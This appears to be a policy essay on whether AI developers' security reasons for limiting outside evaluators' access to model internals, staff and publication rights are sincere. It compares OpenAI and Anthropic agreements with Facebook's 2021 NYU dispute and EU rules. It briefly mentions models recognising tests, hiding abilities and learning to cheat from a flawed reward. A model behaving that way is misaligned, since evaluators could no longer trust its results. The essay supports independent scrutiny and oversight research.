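OpenAI was evidently willing to let outsiders analyse its models' internals when it wanted the results. Apollo Research had argued in May that evaluators should get activations by default wherever a model might be recognising tests or hiding its abilities, yet the published terms of its agreement with OpenAI don't mention activations. This is some evidence of a mismatch, but it would be stronger if Apollo had asked for activations in these negotiations and OpenAI had refused on security grounds. Neither has said that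 this happened.

The agreements disappointed many researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, pointed out that OpenAI had given METR a narrower task than METR proposed.

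OpenAI has an obvious security reason for refusing to share its Slack messages, which may contain passwords, trade secrets and personal information. An investigator would also look there for evidence that staff had raised a concern and managers had ignored it. An outsider can't tell from the refusal alone whether security or avoiding scrutiny mattered more to OpenAI.

Still, the agreements are evidence against the harshest version of the charge, that developers are determined to avoid scrutiny. A company with that aim would be unlikely to have invited back METR, which had just co-written a critical report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive includes source code and training data, which could help a rival more than the activations from a few thousand prompts. A developer that gives an evaluator such material accepts some risk for the sake of scrutiny. It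 also weakens any argument that the same evaluator can't safely train a probe on the company's servers.

### Who controls the findings?

After granting access, developers can still limit scrutiny by controlling what evaluators publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

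Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

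Ten days after the date in Reuters' account, Anthropic gave METR most of what critics wanted. It can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, which reviews the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's risk report, is on a lower tier and still needs approval to publish.

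OpenAI had asked for more control a few months earlier. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post because of the sensitive information involved. METR had worked through an interface, with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. The legal staff could have been checking for trade secrets. Communications staff usually protect a company's reputation, so security alone doesn't explain their role, although they may also have been coordinating the timing of the announcement.

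Security is a good reason to remove a working jailbreak from a report, or to delay publishing it until the developer has fixed the problem, but not to remove the conclusion that the model is easy to jailbreak. However, conclusions aren't always easy to separate from sensitive details. If a model learned to cheat because one of its training tasks accidentally rewarded cheating, an evaluator has to describe the task to explain what happened, and the developer may regard the task as a trade secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

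Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

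OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo itself because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", Mother Jones reported. A security risk might affect the public, while a leaked trade secret mainly hurts OpenAI, and infeasibility may only mean that nobody has built the necessary tool. OpenAI alone decides whether a reason applies. If Apollo's reports stated which reason OpenAI gave for each gap, readers could at least see how often it cited security.

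Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. METR and Redwood Research said OpenAI's feedback on their Hugging Face report had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A developer that can choose its evaluators therefore has some influence over their reports, even if it never mentions security.

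### Do commercial partners get more than critics?

If a developer's security objection is sincere and well founded, it should apply to anyone who poses the same risk, including any companies that help the developer make money.

Some of these partners get far more than evaluators ask for. Amazon sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service. According to Amazon's documentation, it copies each provider's model software into accounts that Amazon operates and the provider can't enter. OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would continue to cover model architecture and weights. Yet Anthropic keeps its architecture from METR, or at least out of METR's reports.

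But these partners pose less risk than a typical evaluator. Amazon and Microsoft are among the best-defended companies in the world, have invested billions in the developers and would suffer badly from a leak. There are only a few such partners, and a university laboratory can't match their security or their stake in preventing a leak. A developer can therefore consistently trust Amazon with the weights and refuse to send them to the laboratory. It can't consistently claim, however, that weights are too dangerous to leave its own premises under any conditions. An evaluator who wants to compute gradients on the developer's servers is also asking for much less access than Amazon has.

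A closer comparison is between two evaluators of the same developer. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Accenture was already a commercial partner. Tom's Guide reported that the two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025. Evaluators had published an open letter arguing that no embedded evaluator should have other significant business with the company it assesses.

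Accenture's commercial relationship with Anthropic doesn't seem to have given it more access than a critic could get, which is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't favour friendly evaluators. METR, a non-profit, got employee-like access and the right to publish without approval, while Anthropic described its other evaluator partnerships as being at an early stage, with more limited rights. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so experience may explain the difference.

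### Does the objection lapse for older models?

If developers worried only about misuse, they should guard a model's internals less closely once open models have surpassed it. There is little sign that they do. In 2024, OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of two versions of GPT-3.5, and it kept withholding the model's weights after open models were clearly better.

At least one other developer has published the weights of a model it had already replaced with newer ones. Elon Musk's company xAI did so with Grok 2 in August 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a standing programme that lets researchers study the internals of retired models.

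Withholding an old model such as GPT-3.5 is probably the clearest mismatch between a developer's stated reason and the actual risk, but only if the stated reason is misuse. Trade secrets are a more plausible explanation, because an old model's design may still reveal how the company builds its new ones. Cost is another, because the company would have to keep the model running on expensive hardware, build an interface for researchers and answer their questions, all for a product that no longer earns anything. Either reason would be consistent with withholding the model, but a developer that kept citing cyberattacks would owe researchers an explanation of what GPT-3.5 could add to them.

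Developers' rules can also hinder researchers who use only the public product, which suggests that developers guard more than internals. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies' terms of service deter good-faith safety research, because the prompts that reveal a flaw may also break the rules and researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They asked companies to commit to taking no legal action against good-faith research that follows the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and to protecting such researchers from unjustified suspension.

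Companies have a legitimate reason for rules against dangerous requests, because they can't tell whether a request for help making a poison comes from a researcher or a poisoner. But promising not to sue people who turn out to be researchers wouldn't help poisoners, so a company couldn't easily cite security as a reason to refuse.

Longpre and colleagues also thought companies' own access programmes were a poor substitute for such protection, because the companies select the participants. The 2026 agreements have the same weakness.

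### Is anyone being insincere?

The closest thing to inside evidence comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during a collaboration with outsiders. thezvi quotes their objections to the November agreements. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

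His account suggests that OpenAI was slow to keep a promise, but it isn't evidence that the people setting the terms didn't believe their own security reasons. The researchers also have a grievance against the company, although that doesn't make their account false. Court proceedings such as California's could eventually reveal internal messages that settle the question either way.

### Facebook and the New York University researchers

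A company's stated reason for limiting scrutiny can sometimes be checked, as in a 2021 dispute between Facebook and researchers at New York University. Volunteers installed the researchers' browser extension, Ad Observer, to send in copies of the political advertisements Facebook showed them. The team used the data to study misinformation and found gaps in Facebook's public archive of political advertising.

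On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their other access to its data. The company said the extension had collected information about people who hadn't consented, and that it had acted to protect privacy in line with its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

Two days later, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped the company wasn't using privacy as a pretext. Facebook then acknowledged that the settlement hadn't forced it to disable the accounts. The people who hadn't consented were advertisers, whose names appeared on the advertisements. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and concluded that it respected users' privacy.

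The critics could point to a motive for Facebook and a clear mismatch between its stated reason and the facts, but they couldn't prove that the company was insincere. Facebook had reached that settlement after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had collected data on up to 87 million people, so its staff may really have been nervous about outside researchers.

Facebook's case was weaker than an AI developer's, because volunteers sent the researchers what was already on their own screens, while a developer that shares activations reveals something no outsider had before. Facebook's argument failed within days because it relied on a legal document that the FTC had negotiated and could interpret. When an AI developer says that an interface would endanger its weights, outsiders usually have no comparable authority to ask whether that is true.

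### Security objections under the EU's Digital Services Act

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a researcher studying risks to society can apply to a national regulator for data held by a very large online platform or search engine. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and needs it for the project. If the researcher meets these conditions, the regulator sends the company a reasoned request for the data.

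The platform then has 15 days to object. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. When it objects, it has to propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.

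Suppose this procedure applied to AI, and a developer objected to giving a researcher raw activations because someone could use them to reconstruct the weights. The developer would have to suggest an alternative, such as training probes on its own servers and returning only the accuracy scores. A developer with a real security problem would lose little, but one using security as an excuse would have to either accept the alternative or explain to a regulator why that was dangerous too.

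The procedure for non-public data has operated only since October 2025, and it was designed for platforms' data rather than model internals. Apollo Research proposes something similar for AI, which it calls access parity. Outside evaluators would get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

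### The access clause in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has no comparable procedure for researchers. It relies largely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers of the most capable models can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

An appendix to the Code lists what evaluation teams need, including access to activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate". Apollo Research reads this as a standard for developers' in-house teams. The Code is much less definite about how deep outside evaluators' access should be, and Apollo wants the EU to clarify this. A developer could therefore follow the Code while giving its own staff access to gradients and arguing that a chat interface is appropriate for outsiders.

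The Code is firmer about what happens after a model's release. Developers commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written-out reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the model and publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must avoid endangering the public, respect users' data and follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. Developers may delay publication by at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

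This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, though it protects only evaluators the developer has accepted. It also sensibly treats the security objection as a reason to delay publication for a limited time. However, like the Code's other requirements for external evaluation, it does not apply to models that count as "similarly safe or safer" relative to one already assessed.

### The European Commission's own powers

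Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without a developer's invitation. It can do so to judge compliance when the documents the developer has supplied aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which seems broad enough to include activations and gradients. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

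A developer can't refuse such a request just by citing trade secrets, because the Act protects them by requiring the Commission and anyone working for it to keep them confidential. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An outside researcher could therefore study a closed model's internals without being chosen by the developer, but only if the Commission opens an evaluation and appoints that researcher.
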